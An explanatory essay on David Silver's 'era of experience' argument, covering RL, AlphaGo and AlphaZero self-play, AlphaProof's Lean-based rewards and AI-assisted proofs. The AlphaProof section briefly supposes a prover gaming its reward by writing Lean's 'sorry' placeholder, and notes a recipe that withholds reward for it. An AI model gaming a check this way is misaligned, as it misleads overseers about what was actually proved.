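# David Silver on the "era of experience": the Google DeepMind podcast episode "Is Human Data Enough?" (April 2025)

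## What Silver argues in the episode

Google DeepMind's *Is Human Data Enough?* (10 April 2025) is a 50-minute podcast episode in which the mathematician Hannah Fry interviews David Silver, then the company's vice president of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it more numerical reward. Silver argues that AI trained on human data, meaning text, examples and ratings that people produce, will stay close to what people already know. To go much further, he says, AI systems will have to learn mainly from experience, meaning data they generate themselves by interacting with an environment.

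Silver was one of DeepMind's first employees and played a central role in the game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. He had explained the first two to Fry on the same podcast, in DeepMind's *Go to Zero* (2019). He has since left the company to found a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in January 2026 in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. In April the start-up raised $1.1 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, to pursue superintelligence through RL, as Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Silver therefore made his case in 2025 on a podcast that his employer had commissioned, and his new company depends on that case being right.

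Most of the episode is spent on examples. In Google DeepMind's chapter list, the introduction to the "era of experience" takes about two minutes. The conversation then covers AlphaZero and "move 37", a move by AlphaGo that startled Go players, until past the 15-minute mark. The next nine minutes are about RL and human feedback. AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, and the mathematics Olympiads are discussed from 24:30 to 35:00. The episode then spends about eight minutes on "experience based methods" and a minute on Fry's reflections, and the Go professional Fan Hui joins for the last six minutes.

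*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by Silver and Richard Sutton, is the better source for the general argument. Google DeepMind links to it under the video as a "position paper". Sutton wrote the well-known textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with Barto and supervised Silver's doctorate, as The Decoder noted in *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. The essay is a preprint of a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book edited by George Konidaris. The book was still forthcoming in May 2026, when John Rust responded to the essay in *The Shape of the Ask*.

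### Rewards, language models and human ratings

In RL the learner is an *agent*. At each step it observes its situation, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that computes that number from what happened. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the last.

Because a good move may pay off only much later, the agent's target is the discounted sum of all future rewards:

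Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The choice of γ matters a good deal for the long-lived agents Silver has in mind. For an assistant that acts once a day, a benefit that arrives a hundred days after the first reward keeps about 37% of its weight if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.9, the benefit keeps only about 0.003%, and the agent will in effect ignore it.

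Many agents pursue this sum by learning a *policy*, which is the rule for choosing actions, and a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The value function lets the agent tell a promising position from a poor one without waiting for the end of the game.

Engineers, by contrast, first train a large language model (LLM) on an enormous amount of human text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding ones. Each time, they adjust the network so that it assigns a higher probability to the token the human writer used. Training at this stage does not depend on whether the text is true or whether the advice in it works.

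Further training, which uses RL, then makes the model useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers and pick the better one. A second network typically learns to predict their choices, and the LLM trains with those predictions as its reward.

RLHF is therefore a kind of RL, but Silver and Sutton regret how much of earlier RL it left out. Human experts replaced the value function. Strong starting knowledge from human text reduced the need for exploration (trying actions whose results are unknown). Reasoning in human terms reduced the need for a world model, a learned prediction of what an action will do. Silver and Sutton grant that these changes drove rapid progress, but think they also limited what the resulting systems can achieve.

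### The ceiling

Laid out in steps, the argument in the essay runs like this:

1. The human data that can still improve a strong model is running out.
2. People who rate an answer before anyone knows its consequences cannot reward an idea whose merit they fail to see.
3. Data from an agent's own experience gets better as the agent does.
4. Therefore superhuman ability, across many important subjects, needs experience.

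The first premise combines two claims that are better considered separately. One is that the supply of high-quality human data is running out. Silver and Sutton write that most high-quality sources "have either already been, or soon will be consumed", and that progress from supervised learning on human data is "demonstrably slowing". They give no figure or citation for either statement, though the essay has 45 references. The other claim is that existing text does not contain what nobody has discovered, such as a new theorem. This claim is more reliable because it would hold even if the supply of text were endless, although whether a learner can get from old texts to new theorems is a separate question.

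The ceiling comes from the second premise. Suppose an LLM proposes an experiment that would succeed but looks misguided to the expert who rates it. The expert's low rating becomes a low reward. Training then makes the model less likely to propose experiments of that kind, and so less likely to make the discovery. Strictly, the ceiling is what raters can recognise, which is somewhat higher than what they could come up with themselves, since plenty of people can follow a proof they would never have found.

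A similar limit applies to habits of thought. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent that learned to reason from human examples 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of animism. A thousand years ago it might have used theistic terms, 300 years ago Newtonian mechanics, and 50 years ago quantum mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and changing their minds based on the results. Silver and Sutton think that without such contact with the world, even a very sophisticated agent becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already know.

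The third premise is partly a response to the proposal to fill a shortage of human data with synthetic data. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an agent soon outgrows any fixed method of generating synthetic data. Experience improves as the agent does, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never saw. In self-play, where a program learns a game against copies of itself, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

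The essay is inconsistent about how strong its conclusion is. Near the start, it says that imitating humans "in isolation has not and likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics, and that relying on human raters "usually" leads to a ceiling. Several pages later, it says without qualification that agents under human-centred RL "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Silver's later talks also lean towards the stronger claim. At the 2025 Heidelberg Laureate Forum, Physics World reported, he said that supplying existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", namely how it can learn to solve problems for itself. By November, the abstract of his Cambridge talk *The Era of Experience* (Silver, 2025) called the transition "inevitable". The essay's premises better support the cautious version, because they give reasons to expect a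 limit on training from human data alone, but not on training that combines human data with other sources.

### A judged recipe and a tasted cake

An everyday example in the essay is an assistant that suggests cake recipes. Under the first arrangement, an expert scores each recipe by reading it, without anyone baking the cake, and the score is the reward. If the recipe calls for an odd ingredient that happens to work, the expert may well mark it down, and the assistant learns to leave it out. Under the second arrangement, the user bakes the cake, eats it and reports whether it was tasty. The reward then depends on the result, so the assistant can learn that the odd ingredient works.

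Silver and Sutton call the expert's score "human prejudgement" and the eater's report a *grounded reward*, one that measures the consequences of an action. They expect the eater's reports to eventually lead to better help than the expert's scores. The reports take longer to collect, since a rater can score many recipes in the time it takes to bake one cake. In the essay, Silver and Sutton do not compare how much an agent learns per hour from each.

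A person makes the judgment in both arrangements, before the consequences in one and after them in the other. This is why "Welcome to the Era of Experience" adds in a footnote that experience and human data are "not exact opposites". Its example is a dog, which learns entirely from experience, including its dealings with humans. The same is true of an agent whose environment includes people.

The line between human data and experience is blurred elsewhere too. In their essay, Silver and Sutton cite the reasoning model of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as a success for self-generated data. The model wrote its own attempts at problems, and DeepSeek rewarded the ones that reached the right answer. Yet they also treat training a model's reasoning to match human experts' answers as part of the era of human data. The two procedures have much in common. A charitable reading is that experience comes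 in degrees, increasing as an agent generates more of its own attempts and as its reward depends less on someone's opinion of them.

### Four features of the new era

Grounded reward is one of four ways in which Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from the LLMs of early 2025.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" predicts that agents will live in long *streams* of experience. The typical chatbot exchange was a short episode in which a user asked a question, the chatbot answered, and little or nothing carried over to the next conversation. The paper describes a language tutor that follows one learner for months or years, finds gaps in the learner's knowledge and adapts its teaching. Such an agent can take a step that looks useless or even harmful today because it helps later, so a discount factor close to 1 becomes important.

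Their *actions and observations* will also go beyond dialogue. An LLM that only exchanges text with a user observes only what the user types. A scientific agent could read environmental sensors, operate a telescope remotely or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. The paper describes early signs of this in prototype agents that used a computer through the same screen and controls as a person. It predicts that agents will combine such "human-friendly" interfaces with code and direct connections to other software.

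*Rewards* will come from the environment. An agent looking for a stronger material could be rewarded for tensile strength, as calculated by a materials simulator. A simulator is a product of human knowledge, so this example is less grounded than the cake. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes such signals as plentiful and lists more than twenty, including error rates, exam results, energy consumption, profit and "likes". The paper acknowledges that no single signal would make a good general assistant, and proposes a reward function that adapts to user feedback.

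The last feature is *planning and reasoning*, which need not be in human terms. LLMs that "think" before they answer do so largely in human language, and Silver and Sutton consider it highly unlikely that this is the best medium for computation. They also want planning to use a world model. For example, a health assistant might predict how recommending a local gym or a health podcast would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, choose one, and then correct its model when the real measurements arrive. Of the four claims, the one about non-human thought has the least support. Silver and Sutton write that more efficient mechanisms "surely exist", but the only system they name as having learned to reason in a markedly non-human way is AlphaProof.

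### Why earlier RL stayed inside games

None of this is new in principle, so Silver and Sutton have to explain why RL had not already delivered it despite a run of famous successes. They list backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Stratego, Atari games, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo, and call this, roughly, the "era of simulation". A simulator lets an agent easily play an enormous number of games, and the rules determine who has won. Real tasks are open-ended and involve several goals at once, few of which come with a score. Silver and Sutton write that RL agents did not make the move from simulation to tasks like these.

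Two items on the list are not games. One is a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, and the other is the cooling of Google's data centres. They still fit the diagnosis because success is easy to measure in both, by whether the cube is solved and how much electricity the cooling uses. If that diagnosis is right, the lack of a clear number to optimise held RL back more than the physical world itself did.

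LLMs acquire a very broad competence without anyone writing a reward function for each task, because they imitate human text, which contains examples of almost every kind of task. Researchers largely dropped learning from experience in favour of this breadth. In 2025, Silver and Sutton thought that breadth and learning from experience could be combined, because agents had begun to act on real computers and RL had begun to work on open-ended reasoning problems. They most wanted to recover an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself. Their example was AlphaZero, which found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

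## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: learning Go without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation. Programmers also didn't know how to write down how a strong player judges who is ahead. A million-dollar prize for a program that could beat a professional expired in 2000. Silver recalled in the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that the strongest program at that point lost to a nine-year-old who had given it nine free moves.

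From there, DeepMind's programs reached superhuman play while relying less and less on human knowledge. AlphaGo first learned from human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with only the rules.

### AlphaGo began by copying people

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's next move and was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. A copy then played against earlier versions of itself and was rewarded for winning. This copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

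AlphaGo also needed a value network to judge positions, and human games were poor training data for it. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The agent's own data thus replaced inadequate human data, much as Silver now proposes on a larger scale.

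However, the same paper reports that when AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, the network that imitated people supplied better candidate moves than the stronger network that had trained to win. Silver and colleagues presumed that people pick a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo, which used both kinds of learning, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015.

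### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero starts with random settings and no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its single network, which has two outputs: a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate, v, of whether the player to move will win, from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Training repeats four steps.

1. **Propose.** The network takes a position and outputs **p** and v.
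2. **Search.** The program explores continuations from that position in 1,600 simulations. At each point it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far. U is a bonus that grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks each time the search tries it. The share of visits that each move ends up with gives a new set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually much stronger than **p**.
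3. **Play.** The program chooses moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's.
4. **Train.** The researchers' algorithm adjusts the network so that **p** moves towards **π** and v moves towards z. The next games start from the improved network.

The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

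The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third penalizes large values of the network's parameters θ, to keep the network from fitting the training games too closely. The constant c sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose a position has only three sensible moves, A, B and C. The network assigns them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and estimates v as 0.2. The search finds that B is better than the network estimated and visits the moves 400, 1,120 and 80 times, so **π** is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The player goes on to win, so z is 1. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second, using natural logarithms, is about 1.09. Leaving out the small third term, the loss is 1.73. If training later changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 and v to 0.4, the loss falls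 to about 1.19. The network now gives B the highest probability before any search, and the next search can explore the moves that follow B more deeply.

No person rates any move in this loop. The search and the network can both be wrong about B, but the rules determine the final score, so z is a grounded reward in Silver's terms.

### What the matches and comparisons establish

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, and a larger one trained for 40. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Both systems played earlier versions of AlphaGo, and AlphaZero also played two leading programs, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi.

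| Program | Training | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days, 4.9 million games | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 700,000 training steps | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | – | 40 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 700,000 training steps | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 700,000 training steps | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |

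The AlphaGo Zero team trained a second network, with the same architecture as the self-taught one, to predict moves in human games. It got a record 60.4% of them right, and it also predicted the winners of professional games better than the self-taught network did. Yet the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training, which shows that predicting experts' moves is a different skill from playing well.

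The 100–0 score does not isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, also had an older network design. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and that merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. A 200-point gap means the stronger side wins about 75% of games. The AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so the better network design may explain much of that gap.

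AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same architecture and learning algorithm but started from human games. Zero beat it 89–11. However, Master also used some handcrafted inputs and a cruder way of evaluating positions, so the match doesn't show how much of the defeat was due to starting from human games. The experiments prove that a program can reach superhuman Go without human games, but they are much weaker evidence that starting from human games does lasting harm.

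Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours of training it focused on capturing stones, like a beginner, and by 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. Oddly, it learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

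AlphaZero's contribution was a single method that worked for all three games. It dropped the tricks that exploited Go's symmetry and used almost the same settings for each game, though it trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. Some chess players objected to the conditions of the 2017 match, which gave each side a fixed minute per move. In the final paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, the team reported a longer match against Stockfish under conditions closer to tournament play. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six.

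### Move 37

Silver and Fry spend five minutes on an example from the older program, AlphaGo. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players had learned to avoid this so early in a game because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. A commentator checked the screens for a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Google reported after the match that, according to AlphaGo's data, the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000.

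AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1. The American Go E-Journal reported at the time that the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead well into the second game. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw such a move. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said, according to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo page.

The 1-in-10,000 figure fits how AlphaGo worked. A network trained on human moves suggested where the search should look first, and it would have ranked move 37 very low. But the search also used a value network trained on self-play to evaluate positions. Once the search had tried move 37 and kept reaching good positions, the move's high average value outweighed its low starting probability.

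After losing to AlphaGo, Fan Hui worked with DeepMind and co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper. He also analysed the games against Lee with two top professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, in commentaries that the American Go E-Journal announced in September 2016. In *The story of AlphaGo* he says that no experienced human would have played move 37, and that AlphaGo's decisions are "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". That description fits AlphaGo Zero better than the version that played move 37, which had trained on 30 million positions from human games.

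Move 37 has some independent support from KataGo, a later self-taught program, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). The move is therefore good evidence that a program can go beyond the human games it learned from, but weaker evidence that it can do without them. Lee himself found a similarly unlikely move in the fourth game, where his winning move 78 also had a 1-in-10,000 chance by AlphaGo's estimate.

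In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) argues that the move fell short of true invention, which would mean inventing a game as deep as Go. AlphaGo found a new strategy within a game that people had given it.

### The bitter lesson, applied to learning itself

Sutton had drawn a general rule from cases like these in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. The lesson is bitter because adding expert knowledge helps at first and pleases researchers, but later holds back progress.

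Silver had reached a similar view through Go. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that systems that rely on knowledge entered by their programmers have "a ceiling to the capabilities" and become more brittle as the programmers add more. AlphaZero is good evidence for this. Stockfish evaluated about 70 million chess positions a second using features that experts had refined for decades, while AlphaZero evaluated 80,000 using a network that had learned its own features.

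However, Sutton's examples were mostly of researchers writing their own understanding into programs. An LLM absorbs human knowledge from text through a general learning method that also improves with computation, so one can read his essay as an argument for LLMs. Silver and Sutton need the separate claim that human data imposes a ceiling to use the lesson against LLMs.

Silver has also applied this lesson to reinforcement learning (RL) itself. If a program can find better Go moves than experts, perhaps it can find better learning rules than RL researchers. Google DeepMind's resource list for the episode includes *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and Silver. Their method adjusts two settings that researchers usually fix by hand, the discount factor γ and a number λ that controls how much the agent relies on its own value estimates. The agent first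 learns from some experience under the current settings. The method then checks how well the updated agent does on further experience and shifts γ and λ in the direction that would have improved the result. It set a record at the time across 57 Atari games.

Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues described DiscoRL, a method for discovering reinforcement learning rules, in the 2025 *Nature* paper *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. A second network, the meta-network, produces the targets towards which an agent adjusts its policy and predictions. Many agents learn from these targets in many games, and an outer process changes the meta-network so that they collect more reward. The rule discovered using 57 Atari games beat all existing rules on those games. It also beat leading human-designed algorithms on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to discover it. A version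 discovered using 103 environments did about as well as people at Crafter, a survival game, and came close to the best human-designed algorithm on the puzzle game Sokoban.

In his November 2025 abstract, Silver described these algorithms as "better than any designed by humans". That is fair for Atari and ProcGen, but too strong in general because of the Sokoban results. It also leaves out how much people still designed. In a 2024 TalkRL interview about this line of research, Silver pointed out that people had chosen the objective that the outer process improves, and had shaped the meta-network so that it could express the kinds of algorithm humans had already found. Each game's designers also supplied its reward. DiscoRL is evidence that experience can improve how agents learn when a score already exists.

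### Why Go may be a special case

When Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, they hoped that similar techniques would work on "other structured problems", and named protein folding first. DeepMind later predicted protein structures with AlphaFold, but used a different method. Silver, who argues for learning from experience, told TalkRL that the team had at first treated folding as an RL problem, and that one of his biggest contributions was persuading them to stop. Supervised learning suited the problem better because good data already existed and trial and error added little. He expects RL to matter more in protein design, where there are actions to choose.

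Go suits trial and error unusually well. The program knows the rules exactly, so its search can look many moves ahead and always predict correctly what a move does to the board. Search raised the rating of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero network from 3,055 to 5,185 Elo points. An agent that advises patients or runs a laboratory would have to search with a learned world model, and the model's errors would accumulate with every step it looked ahead.

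Games are also quick to play. AlphaGo Zero needed about 0.4 seconds per move, so at 150 moves a game, its first 4.9 million games would have taken one machine more than nine years. DeepMind ran many machines at once and finished in three days. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games. If each trial took a day, as an experiment or a change of diet easily might, 4.9 million trials in sequence would take more than 13,000 years. Running trials in parallel would help, but it is harder to set up more laboratories than to run more copies of a Go program.

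The reward is also hard to game, which is seldom true elsewhere (Silver gives his answer to that problem in the episode's discussion of alignment). "Welcome to the Era of Experience" credits AlphaZero with "potentially unlimited scalability", but even a perfect reward can stop being informative. In the 2024 interview, Silver explained that AlphaZero's progress in chess had levelled off because, at a very high level, most games against itself end in draws, which give the program little to learn from. He saw no such plateau in Go, where the scoring rules prevent draws.

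The most serious challenge comes from research on Go itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues used RL to train an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, without playing Go well in any ordinary sense. The opponent lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to escape. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the team, learned it and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

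This bears on the idea that self-play supplies whatever an agent needs to learn next. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but because its opponent had the same blind spot, it never faced this trap. Experience improves an agent in the situations it meets, and KataGo, though far stronger on average than any human, could still make a mistake that an amateur could exploit. However, RL also found the weakness. Someone who shares Silver's view could reply that KataGo needed more varied experience, with opponents unlike itself.

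Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that reply and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. This largely stopped the original attacker, but a newly trained attacker won 91% of games. The researchers then alternated between training attackers and training KataGo against them for nine rounds, and a new attacker still won 81% of games. They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently, and attackers beat that program in 78% of games.

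## AlphaProof and the dispute over starting from human data

AlphaZero started with only the rules of its games. Silver and Sutton's leading example outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It learned first from text and code written by people, then from human proofs, and only then from its own attempts. So although AlphaProof is good evidence for learning from experience, it is poor evidence for leaving out human data.

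### A proof checker as the source of reward

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, including Silver, describe AlphaProof in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) as an agent inspired by AlphaZero that learns to find formal proofs. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the ones before.

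The agent observes the goal, which is whatever remains to be proved. Its actions are *tactics*, commands that simplify the goal or split it into parts. Suppose the task is to show that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even. One tactic unpacks the assumption that a is even, giving a number r with a = r + r. A second does the same for b, giving a number s with b = s + s. A third proposes r + s as half of the total, which leaves the equation a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) to prove. A fourth confirms the equation by algebra, which completes the proof. If the agent had proposed r × s in the third step, the algebra would have failed.

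*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the reward as −1 for each step, with a discount factor of 1. The proof above scores −4, and a shorter one would score higher. When a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts. If the two parts need three and five more tactics, the score from just before the split is −1 + min(−3, −5) = −6. One network suggests tactics and estimates the remaining score, and a tree search like AlphaZero's tries the promising ones in Lean. After a split, the search works first on the part that looks hardest. Training then reinforces the steps of each proof that the search completes.

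A proof that passes the kernel is valid whatever an expert thinks of it, so Silver's complaint about human raters doesn't apply to this reward. But an agent rewarded for any code that compiles could learn to write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a step the programmer has yet to prove. *AIProver* (2026) describes a training recipe that gives no reward for proofs that use "sorry" or any axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

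### How much human data AlphaProof used

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton write that AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and that RL then generated a hundred million more. These figures leave out most of the human data. According to Chen and Jiang, the network had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text before it saw any of the human Lean proofs.

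The practice problems also came from people. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several ways, which gave the agent about 80 million formal statements without proofs to attempt. The translations did not have to be accurate, since the agent can still try to prove or disprove a garbled problem. The system prioritized problems that the agent had not solved or solved only some of the time. This kept the practice from being too easy or too hard, which is part of what an equally matched opponent does in self-play.

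Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five students solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together, they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of the 29 required for a gold medal. AlphaProof earned 21 of the 28 points.

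The systems had far more time than the students, who sit two sessions of four and a half hours. One problem took minutes and the others up to three days. People had first translated all of them into formal language by hand. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof used a method called test-time RL. It generated many variants of a problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those until it could prove the original.

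AlphaProof drew on human text again during the contest. Some Olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all pairs of numbers such that…", and Lean can check a proposed answer but can't propose one. In Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), an online thread for Lean users, a reader quotes the paper's explanation that the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary LLM, generate hundreds of candidate answers, and that it guessed correctly every time. All three problems that AlphaProof solved were of this kind.

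Hubert and colleagues conclude that learning at scale from "grounded experience" produces complex reasoning strategies. That seems right, since RL took the agent well beyond the proofs it had imitated. But we can't tell from the Olympiad result how far it would have got without those proofs.

### The proofs of 2025 and 2026

AI systems won medals at the 2025 Olympiad both with and without Lean. Lean's timeline lists a gold for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover, both of which used Lean. Google DeepMind used Gemini directly, without Lean as a checker. A participant in Wieser's thread asked whether this meant that AlphaProof's approach was lacking, but nobody answered.

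ByteDance continued to use formal proofs. Its *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) starts from an earlier prover, goes through a supervised stage, and then trains by RL with a reward of 1 for a complete proof that Lean verifies and −1 for anything else. The team removed every problem that the model proved more than three times in a short trial, so that training focused on problems near the limit of its ability.

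The famous results of 2026, however, came from general-purpose models. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI describes it as a reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The arrangement it found gains roughly 1% more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles, whereas Erdős had expected almost no gain. The Decoder reported that the proof used tools from algebraic number theory rather than geometry. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

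Later results mostly used Lean to confirm proofs that a model had already found. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved the problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* for about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. People and the model then wrote the manuscripts together, and the model put each argument into Lean afterwards. In September a stronger OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time in three dimensions. According to The Next Web, that took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that OpenAI also formulated this result in Lean. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific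 understanding*, the proof was ready on 18 October and its Lean version a day later.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it a day later. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depend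 only on Lean's three standard axioms.

This proof drew on human knowledge from both the literature and Alpöge. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge spent months steering the search, whereas most of OpenAI's hundreds of October results came from a single prompt. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

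OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on human text first and use RL afterwards, but they have said little publicly about how much of the models' mathematical ability comes from each stage. It is also unclear to what extent Lean provided rewards in training these models, as it did for AlphaProof.

Despite that gap, the results bear on Silver's argument, because they show that a system that starts from human text can reach theorems that no text contained. This counts against the most sweeping reading of the essay, that human data traps a model at the human level. It doesn't refute Silver's more careful claim, because these models also had RL, which quite plausibly made the difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, draws a similar inference in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Yudkowsky expects the methods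 to generalise to anything "you can definitely test". If he is right, a reliable test of success matters most, and that is close to what Silver means by grounded reward.

### Not enough, or better left out?

This debate mixes two claims, that human data alone is not enough and that it is better left out. AlphaProof and its successors fit the first claim well. They can't support or refute the second, because all of them used human data and nobody has trained a comparable system without it.

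Sutton leans towards the second. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs are the wrong foundation. He argued that an LLM learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. Because predicting the next token gives the model no goal in the world, he said, nothing that happens there can show it was wrong. Patel suggested that imitation might supply a *prior*, a reasonable set of initial beliefs for RL to correct. Sutton objected that a prior is a first guess at the truth, and that an LLM's training contains no truth to guess at.

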